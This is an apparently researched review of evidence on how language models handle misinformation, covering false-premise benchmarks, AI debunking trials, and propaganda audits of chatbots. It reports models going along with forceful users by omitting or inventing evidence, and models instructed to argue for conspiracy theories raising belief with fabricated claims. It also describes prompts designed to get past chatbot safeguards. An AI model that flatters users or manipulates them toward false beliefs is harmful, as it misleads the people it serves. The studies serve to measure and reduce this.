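This trade-off is common. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found on four sets of questions that methods that caught more false assumptions also tended to reject more true ones. To find out why, they asked models whether each assumption, presented on its own, was true. The assumptions came from Cancer-Myth and from Syn-QA², a set of simple facts about named people and things, each paired with an altered, false version.

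| Model | Cancer-Myth: false rejected | Cancer-Myth: true accepted | Syn-QA²: false rejected | Syn-QA²: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 98% | 22% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100% | 17% | 96% | 15% |

The models caught nearly all the false assumptions about cancer, but only because they rejected most assumptions of any kind. The researchers judged that about 13% of the questions in a sample of 100 real chatbot questions contained a false assumption. At that rate, Gemini without reasoning or search would judge about 41% of the cancer assumptions correctly, while a program that accepted every assumption would get 87%. This comparison gives equal weight to needless corrections and missed false assumptions, although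 in medicine missing a false assumption may do more harm.

Gemini accepted far more of the true assumptions in Syn-QA², perhaps because those facts are easier to confirm. This fits Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's explanation that models reject whatever they cannot confirm. Such a model would gain more from learning further truths than from learning myths, which would be more useful to a model that accepts any assumption it doesn't recognise as false.

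### Going along with the user

Models also challenge myths less often when the user states them forcefully. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, phrased about 13,000 claims in five ways. For the microchip rumour, the most neutral version would ask whether vaccines contain chips, and the most forceful would demand a report, with citations, on the chips in vaccines. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70% under the most forceful wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, responding correctly to 73.7% of false claims and 86.2% of true ones.

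The claims were the same in every version, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the models did worse as the wording became more forceful. Of 240 reviewed answers in which two open models supported a false claim, 43% left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and about 12% made up evidence. The likely cause is a habit of agreeing with users, which developers would have to address in post-training whatever text they used for pretraining.

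Some misguided questions contain no false claim. *XYBench* (2026) tests questions in which the user has chosen the wrong method. For example, someone who wants to know a file's type might ask how to extract the last three characters of its name, a method that fails for "photo.jpeg". To help, a model has to work out what the user is trying to do, and a list of known falsehoods would be little help with that.

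### Nonsense that nobody believes

A model can reject some falsehoods it has never encountered. *BullshitBench v2* has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms but make no sense. Some rely on a made-up framework that sounds plausible. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025, when new Claude models began pushing back more than 70% of the time.

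The nonsense in the questions was new, so the models are unlikely to have learned it as a falsehood. They must have noticed a conflict with what they knew, or learned in post-training to question odd requests. This is encouraging for truth-only training because it suggests that a model could also reject an unfamiliar rumour. But incoherent questions may be easier to reject than a rumour that has survived because people find it persuasive. Also, all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

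### Grover and machine-written news

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) seemed to show that the best detector of fake news is a model that can write it. For the paper, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained a language model called Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles from sites that Google News indexed. Grover could write an article from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". When it rewrote human-written propaganda, raters' average trust in the articles rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

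The researchers then trained several models to distinguish Grover's articles from human ones, using 5,000 examples of Grover's writing. A version of Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other models.

However, the task was to tell machine-written text from human text, whether or not it was true. Grover's advantage came from how its own text was generated. It avoided strange word choices by sampling each token only from the most probable ones, which together accounted for a share *p* of the total probability. If its probabilities matched human usage, a person would stay within that set for *n* tokens in a row with probability *pⁿ*, which is only about 1.7% when *p* is 0.96 and *n* is 100. A long passage without a single unlikely token is therefore suspicious, and a copy of Grover is best placed to identify which tokens are unlikely under Grover's probabilities.

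A detector like this would flag a true story by Grover and pass a lie by a person, unless someone retrained it to tell true stories from false ones. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on "distributional features rather than evidence". Their result therefore does not support the idea that a model must know false claims to recognise them. It is also a problem for truth-only training, because a model trained on ordinary news sites could still write convincing propaganda.

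Later work found that the advantage was limited. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites research in which neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews. Its own method is to find mismatches between an article and its pictures and captions, which is closer to checking evidence. In *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023), Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues altered the articles given to Grover's detector and found weaknesses in it.

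### Human lies

Knowing common myths would not help a model judge whether someone really likes a friend, and the facts needed to check are usually unavailable. Models and people both find such judgements hard. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people were right only 50 to 53% of the time and judged 59 to 64% of statements to be true, while language models judged 67 to 99% to be true.

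An overall accuracy score can hide this bias. If half the statements are lies and a judge calls a share *T* of all statements true, then

accuracy on truths − accuracy on lies = 2*T* − 1.

At *T* = 0.67, the judge's accuracy is 34 percentage points higher on truths than on lies. At *T* = 0.99 the difference is 98 points, so the judge catches at most 2% of lies, although its overall accuracy could still be around 50%.

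Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the opposite bias in Markowitz and Levine's (2025) *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, which reports 12 studies that varied the model's persona, the kind of communication and the share of lies. The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when judging truths and lies about feelings towards friends. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that the model was generally more inclined than people to call statements lies, and much less accurate. A model with this bias may catch many lies only because it calls so many statements lies, including many true ones.

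These models are now old, and a more capable one might do better, though Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) concluded in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* that greater capability alone does not solve the problem. We can learn little about training text from these results, because a general tendency to answer "true" or "lie" does not show that a model knows either falsehoods or the truth.

### State propaganda

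Propaganda is a better test of what models know, because many of its claims are public and can be checked. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote queries based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

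Chatbots might have recognised the stories, known facts that contradicted them, or found a debunking online. The queries came from false stories, so the test also does not measure how often the chatbots would dismiss a true report that sounded like propaganda.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Some answers contained misinformation even when Full Fact had already published an article on the subject. A model may fail to find a correction, or find it and not use it, so developers can't assume that web search will make up for what they leave out of the training data.

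### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn much more from these benchmarks by comparing circulating myths with newly invented falsehoods that contradict the same facts and sound equally plausible. They would also need to include surprising truths, to catch models that reject everything. They could write each claim once in the style of an encyclopaedia and once in the style of a conspiracy forum, and test matched models trained with and without text about the myths.

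| Source of success | Circulating myths compared with invented falsehoods | Effect of changing the style | Effect of removing the myths from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the false claim | Better on circulating myths | Small | Worse on those myths |
| Knowing the truth | About the same | Small | Small |
| Spotting style | About the same | Large | Small, if similar writing remains |

Researchers could also include the model suggested earlier, trained on accurate accounts of people's mistakes but not on the false claims themselves. Comparing it with the others would show whether a model learns anything about the myths from believers' posts that it would not learn from polls and fact-checks.

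## Trials in which AI argues with people about conspiracy theories

Since 2024, researchers have had AI models talk with people about conspiracy theories they believe, to test whether the models can persuade them. Benchmarks can show whether a model gives a good answer to a myth, but not whether a believer would find it convincing. To change someone's mind, a model has to address that person's version of the theory and the evidence they give for it. This seems to require knowing a good deal about conspiracy theories, and the same knowledge could help a model spread them.

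### The 2024 trial

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo summed up the theory in a short statement, which each person rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The model then received the person's explanation and rating, and instructions to talk them out of the belief. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the person rated the statement again.

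A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. The researchers needed this group because they had kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, even if nothing has changed their minds.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations. After the conversation, 27.4% of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. A second experiment with slightly different questions found a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. Even if everyone who didn't reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7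 points. People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by only 5.8 points.

According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

The exact figures need some caution because the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, has 2,044 believers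 in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### What the model had to know

Two people may believe the vaccine microchip story for different reasons. One may have seen videos of magnets sticking to people's arms. A model can answer that from ordinary facts, because the vaccines contain no magnetic metal. The other may mention "the Microsoft patent with 666 in it", which is a 2020 patent application, WO2020060606, for a system that would reward people with cryptocurrency for body activity measured by a sensor. A model not trained on the rumour might have information about the application but fail to connect it with vaccines.

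The 2024 trial tested this kind of knowledge across many theories, because participants chose their own theories and evidence. The conversations significantly reduced belief in 11 of the 12 types of theory that were common enough to analyse, so GPT-4 Turbo evidently knew enough about most of them to give relevant answers. But the trial can't show whether the model learned this from believers' posts or from debunking articles, which a careful filter would keep.

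### Taking away the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it work. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4 under eight conditions. Two were checks on how the researchers measured belief, and they made no clear difference. The table shows the other six.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
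|---|---|
| Ordinary debunking | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the condition without facts or reasoned arguments had a clearly smaller effect. The 2025 version of *Just the facts* described that effect as null, while the 2026 version reports a small but statistically significant fall in ratings. This experiment had no control group, so some of that fall may be the drift that control groups show. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the ordinary effect, so some of those changes may matter more than the table suggests.

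The instructions for the last version ruled out evidence, counterarguments and reasoning together, so the experiment shows that a model needs something substantial to say, but not how much of it has to come from knowing about conspiracy theories. A model trained only on true text would still have facts and could still reason. It might do nearly as well if facts and reasoning were what mattered, or considerably worse if it couldn't work out which facts would answer a particular believer.

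A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, included a control group that had a conversation about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 in the control group. Relative to the control, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, even though the model had no chance to ask people what they meant by what they had written.

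Other trials suggest that the result doesn't depend on a particular topic or on people's respect for computers. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Tailored conversations reduced belief more than telling people their claim was incorrect, but tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found that the method also worked on much older beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that it worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, concludes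 that chatbots succeed "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

All of these people had agreed to take part in a study. Someone who distrusts official sources may never start such a conversation, or may leave when the model disagrees.

### Theories only a few days old

The best evidence on whether a model needs to have already encountered a theory comes from theories too new to be in its training data. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run 6 to 8 days after the murder of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants thought, for example, that the attack on Trump had been staged or that Israel had killed Kirk.

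Compared with a conversation about cats and dogs, talking to Google's Gemini models reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's murder. The researchers counted people who quit partway through as unchanged, which matters because 32 people left the debunking conversations about Trump and only 3 left the conversations about cats and dogs. The models also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts about each event did. Current facts alone therefore don't explain the effect, and answering each person's own reasons may have helped.

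When little was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and reasoning than models usually do on older theories. It more often stressed how much was unknown, asked what evidence would change the person's mind, and recommended credible sources. A model could do all of this without knowing the rumour, which is encouraging for truth-only training.

These models had still been trained on ordinary web text, which includes decades of theories about the Kennedy assassination and staged attacks, so they may have recognised a familiar pattern in the new theories. The effects were also smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the 2024 trial. Costello and colleagues point out that models can draw on existing investigations and rebuttals when they argue against older theories. The lack of such material for the new theories may explain the smaller effects, but the two sets of trials also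 used different models and measured the beliefs of different people.

In 34 conversations, the model produced the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. A model whose training data lacks a real event may treat a user's accurate account of it as another false belief.

The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the conversations about Trump, the people who had taken part were less likely than the others to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt on his life. The conversations about Kirk had no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

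### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use the same abilities to mislead. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue for or against it. In fact-checks, 91% of the theories were rated false and 2% true.

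| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o's effects on belief were not significantly different when it argued for a conspiracy theory and when it argued against one, unless it had to be accurate. Safeguards made little difference, because the standard model complied with instructions to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations. Very large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory after a debunking conversation, while 7% moved that far towards it after a conversation promoting it. But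 people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

After the final rating, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below. So the new beliefs were still easy to change a few minutes later. Outside an experiment, a correction might come weeks later or not at all, and the person might not know that anyone had set out to mislead them.

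### Telling the model to be accurate

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two thirds, but left debunking about as effective as before. It also reduced the share of false claims in arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. GPT-4o must therefore have been able to argue for a theory and still tell many of the false claims from the true ones, which favours including false text in training.

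In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and people's belief in it fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the conversations where the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

A model with truth-only training could still mislead people by choosing and arranging true statements. For example, researchers have developed a dye that can store a vaccination record under the skin, and the Gates Foundation paid for the work. The model could tell this to someone worried about microchips without adding that no Covid-19 vaccine contains the dye.

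### Whether ignorance would prevent misuse

These trials show that a model that can debunk conspiracy theories can often promote them too. It is less clear whether a model must have read conspiracy theories to promote them. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence. When the models argued for a theory, 40.7% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's. The study did not establish how many of these false claims came from existing conspiracy texts and how many the models made up. A model trained only on true text might also invent evidence if a user named the theory and asked for an argument, just as Grover could write convincing propaganda after training on ordinary news.

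Knowing a theory also doesn't make a model promote it. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 was told to argue for a theory but did so in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among people who talked to it under that instruction. OpenAI does not publish its training data, but a model that debunks so many theories was almost certainly trained on text about them. GPT-5.2's results are therefore evidence against the idea that developers have to remove conspiracy theories from training data to stop a model from promoting them.

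Defenders of truth-only training can answer that it is easier to remove a model's restraint than to teach it what it never learned, as O'Brien and colleagues found with weapons biology. This argument matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. But it is weaker for conspiracy theories than for weapons, because someone building a weapon needs instructions that work, while a propagandist can supply the theory in the prompt and use invented evidence.

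People may also be more cautious about sharing a conspiracy theory than about believing it, which would limit the public harm from an AI that argues for one. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a hypothetical social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. When a model argued for the theory, the largest rise was 8.8 points, with Claude, and it was not quite statistically significant.

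### The comparison nobody has made

No published trial has yet compared models trained with and without conspiracy texts, so it remains plausible that a model could debunk most theories from true facts and the user's own words. Users in these trials described the theory and their evidence before the model replied, and a single reply produced most of the effect. But in ordinary conversations, people often only hint at a theory.

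A trial would need matched models that could persuade people, and the models in O'Brien's filtering study were probably too small. It would also need many participants. With about 350 people in each group, Costello and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point difference (35% of the full effect) between a full conversation and a single message. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people.

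The conversations from the 2024 trial are online, so researchers could begin more cheaply by giving the believers' opening messages to both models. Fact-checkers who didn't know which model wrote each reply could judge whether it showed an understanding of the evidence and answered it correctly. They could score well-known and obscure arguments separately, because a model trained only on true text would have fewer accurate accounts of the obscure ones to learn from.

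## Reports on systems in use: selective training text and exposure to misinformation

Some developers have trained models on selected text, and journalists and researchers regularly check how often public chatbots repeat false claims. These reports cover real products, unlike most experiments so far. But the products differ in size, post-training and web access as well as in training text, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a result.

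### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a family of models for scientific work, the largest with 120 billion parameters. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced them, contrasts their "highly curated" scientific corpus with the web crawls that other developers used. The largest model solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 8.8%.

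Meta also released an online demo that wrote encyclopaedia articles on request. Users soon got it to write fluent nonsense, including a history of bears in space. The team paused the demo after three days, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

Galactica probably made up its history of bears in space rather than repeating a false source. It had learned the style of encyclopaedia articles and which words appear with bears and with spaceflight, and pretraining rewards plausible continuations. A model can combine parts of true sentences into a false one, so training only on true text doesn't guarantee true output.

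It is much less clear whether the selection of text made the problem worse. Papers and reference works seldom show someone correcting a question's false premise, so Galactica may have had few examples to learn from. But the model also lacked the post-training that teaches an assistant to decline a request, and the demo invited people to ask for an article on anything. Models trained on ordinary web text also made things up at the time. Galactica's corpus was not strictly true either, since scientific papers contain errors.

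One result in the paper slightly favours selecting the training text. Galactica did better on TruthfulQA than comparable open models, and its larger versions did better than its smaller ones, although all the scores were low. Lin and colleagues had found that larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful than smaller ones.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took nearly the opposite approach to Galactica, fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's politics board. The Next Web describes the board as a bastion of hate speech and conspiracy theories. Bots running the fine-tuned model then made about 30,000 posts there in a few days, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022).

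Kilcher announced that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful. Fortune (2022) quotes Kilcher as saying it did "significantly better" than similar models, while The Gradient calls its lead on TruthfulQA slight.

GPT-4chan did only slightly better than GPT-J. When the models had to pick one answer from several, GPT-4chan got 22.5% right and GPT-J got 20.2%, a difference of 19 questions out of 817. Guessing would score about 23%. GPT-J scored a little below that, as expected of a model that tends to repeat popular misconceptions, and training on 4chan posts may have weakened this tendency without teaching the model anything true. True answers on this test also tend to be denials, and people on 4chan constantly contradict each other, so the posts may have raised the score that way too. Kilcher admitted that the benchmark might be at fault.

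GPT-J had also been trained on a large general corpus before it was fine-tuned on these posts, so GPT-4chan doesn't show what a model trained from the start on a toxic forum would be like. Li and colleagues' experiment, which varied the share of 4chan text in pretraining, is much better evidence.

### Phi

Microsoft's Phi models train largely on text that other models wrote for the purpose. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the developers of phi-1.5 chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of "textbook-like" text on science, daily life and theory of mind. They added 7 billion tokens from an earlier model's training data. The only non-synthetic part of the mixture was 6 billion tokens of computer code.

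*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) argues for using synthetic text less because it is true than because it can present a subject in digestible steps and is closer to the kind of answer users want.

The Phi models reason well for their size but have weak recall of facts. Microsoft reported that the smallest phi-3 model lacked the capacity to store much factual knowledge and did poorly on trivia. Size doesn't fully explain the weakness, since the phi-4 team found that models trained only on synthetic data did worse on knowledge tests and made more things up than models also trained on web text.

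Phi's weakness comes from its narrow training text, but probably because that text leaves out many truths, not because it leaves out falsehoods. A generated geography textbook will omit most small towns. A filter that removed only false pages would keep the accurate pages about those towns, so Phi's weakness is little evidence of how truth-only training would turn out. Phi's textbooks may also contain errors, because the models that wrote them had learned from the web.

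### Musk's plan to correct the corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed something much closer to truth-only training for Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would retrain it on the result. Business Today (2025) presents the plan as part of Musk's campaign against what he sees as ideological bias in rival models. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite “the entire corpus of human knowledge”* reports that Musk also asked people on X to submit "divisive facts" for the training data, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true.

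Critics objected to who would decide what counted as an error. Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984*. In the novel, clerks rewrite old newspapers to agree with the ruling party's current line. The call for divisive facts added to the worry, because mostly Musk's own followers would answer it.

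A reasonable defence of the plan is that somebody always decides what goes into a training corpus, and the people who write quality filters or edit Wikipedia have biases too. A model that reasons well might also check claims more consistently than thousands of human editors could.

But Grok learned from the same text that Musk calls garbage, so it would have to find errors that it may believe. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models and found that longer reasoning rarely dislodged them. Grok would also find errors most easily on subjects with plenty of accurate sources, where a model needs the least help. Deleting an error also removes the evidence that anyone believed it. Bengio's proposal would instead keep the claim and record who made it.

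xAI has since put part of the idea into practice. In September 2025, Musk described having Grok go through Wikipedia pages, sort the claims into true, partly true and false, and rewrite the pages accordingly. The company launched the result, an online encyclopaedia called Grokipedia, on 27 October with about 885,000 articles. Many were nearly identical to Wikipedia's. Readers could later suggest changes, but Grok decided whether to accept them.

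Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia's launch. They found that Grokipedia cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars, which it cited dozens of times. So the rewriting seems to have let in some of the material that a truth filter should keep out.

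None of this tests truth-only training. Musk said in July 2025 that xAI's next foundation model would use more carefully selected data, but the company does not appear to have published a comparison of a model trained on rewritten text with one trained on the original text.

### China's rule on training data

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The draft required them to be able to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Under the draft, whatever a model generated should also be true and accurate.

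No developer could have met the first requirement with a corpus of ordinary size. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Instead of guaranteeing their training data, companies must take "effective measures" to improve its quality and to increase its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The requirement that output be true likewise became a duty to make it more accurate and reliable. The measures also exempt research and development that does not reach the Chinese public.

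A more specific national standard, which took effect in November 2025, tells developers to sample a source before collecting text from it. They should reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy", a wide category that includes political content the state forbids. The standard is not an example of a truth filter, since it can accept false pages and reject accurate ones about banned subjects, but it does show how easily a government could turn a truth filter to other uses.

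### State media already in the corpus

Many governments control what people publish, so they can influence a model's training data even when developers leave the web unfiltered. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, including searches of open training corpora, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. The audits date from 2023 and 2024. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when the researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English, as Huo notes in reporting NPR's propaganda test. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. The pretraining experiments make it harder to attribute the result to translation or post-training alone.

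The problem may be growing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) analysed 118 million articles from state media and found that the share from outlets under government editorial control, compared with independent state media, had risen sharply in English web crawls over the past decade. News from government-controlled outlets was also over-represented in Belarusian and Uyghur, which have little other text online.

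One European developer responded by filtering Russian state propaganda out of the pretraining data for TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes two filters. One dropped whole websites, including those under EU sanctions, in every language. The other applied only to Russian text and targeted particular topics, such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights.

The argument for the second filter is based on Russian law, under which public opposition to the war can bring up to 15 years in prison. People who disagree therefore stay silent, and Russian-language pages about the war mostly repeat the official position. Krestnikov's experiments with maths problems give this argument some support, because the models partly discounted scattered errors but not a consistent false rule.

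Of the systems covered here, TildeOpen comes closest to a working model with misinformation filtered out of its pretraining data, but its developers can't say whether the filter worked. They had no money for an ablation and did not test for political bias, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They also acknowledge that strict filtering may have removed forums that would have taught the model about Russian society. A model trained without Russians' own discussions of the war might be worse at talking to someone who believes the official account.

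The developers present excluding the sanctioned websites as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The exclusion still involved a judgement, but the EU and national regulators had already made it.

### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard, the company that worked with NPR, has audited leading chatbots regularly since 2024. Its analysts take false claims from its database and ask about each in three ways, described in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). They use a neutral prompt to ask whether the claim is true, a leading prompt to ask about it as if it were true, and a malicious prompt to try to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

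In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The audit covered only ten claims, and NewsGuard picks new ones from the news each time, so a change in the rate between audits may only mean that some claims were harder. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 but shares the results only on request.

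The January figure was lower than the 35% that NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported for August 2025. That rate was up from 18% in August 2024. The chatbots had also stopped refusing to answer by August 2025, so the increase may overstate the decline in their truthfulness.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
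| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| The rest, mainly debunking | 51% | 65% |

So the chatbots gave both more false answers and more good ones. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is far less than double.

The malicious prompts also make these rates hard to interpret. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed a test of its safeguards, but it may still be able to identify the article as false. Someone who asks whether a rumour is true should get a false answer less often than the overall rate suggests.

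### The Pravda network

Much of the concern about propaganda in AI comes from one group of websites. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 sites that spread pro-Russian stories across Europe, which investigators now call the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports an American Sunlight Project estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. The Decoder reports that one site had under 1,000 visitors a day, and many researchers suspect that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

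NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories in early 2025. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their responses, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

Researchers at Manchester, Bern and King's College London got a very different result that April. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts, each in four separate sessions from Britain and four from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the disinformation, and two thirds of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

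The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as failures when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Later tests, including NPR's, produced results between NewsGuard's and the researchers'.

| Test | Chatbots | Prompts | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
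| The Decoder, on NewsGuard's audit, early 2025 | 10 | 15 false stories, including malicious prompts | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, some on widely debunked claims | 5% |
| Huo, July 2026 | 6 | 15 false stories, neutral and leading prompts | About 25% |

Failure rates depend on how a test defines failure. In NPR's test, an answer passed only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Any other answer failed, even if it contained useful warnings. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph.

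The chatbots had much less trouble with a well-publicised falsehood. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

### Gaps in reliable sources

Alyukov and colleagues think that false answers come mainly from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They could check this because three of their prompts were about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, five came from NewsGuard, and five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 14 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 answers to the very specific prompts, and no answers to the prompts about widely debunked claims.

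If the network had influenced chatbots broadly, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. Most of the citations were also fairly harmless. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or came from disinformation sites. The remaining third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes the network look more respectable than it is.

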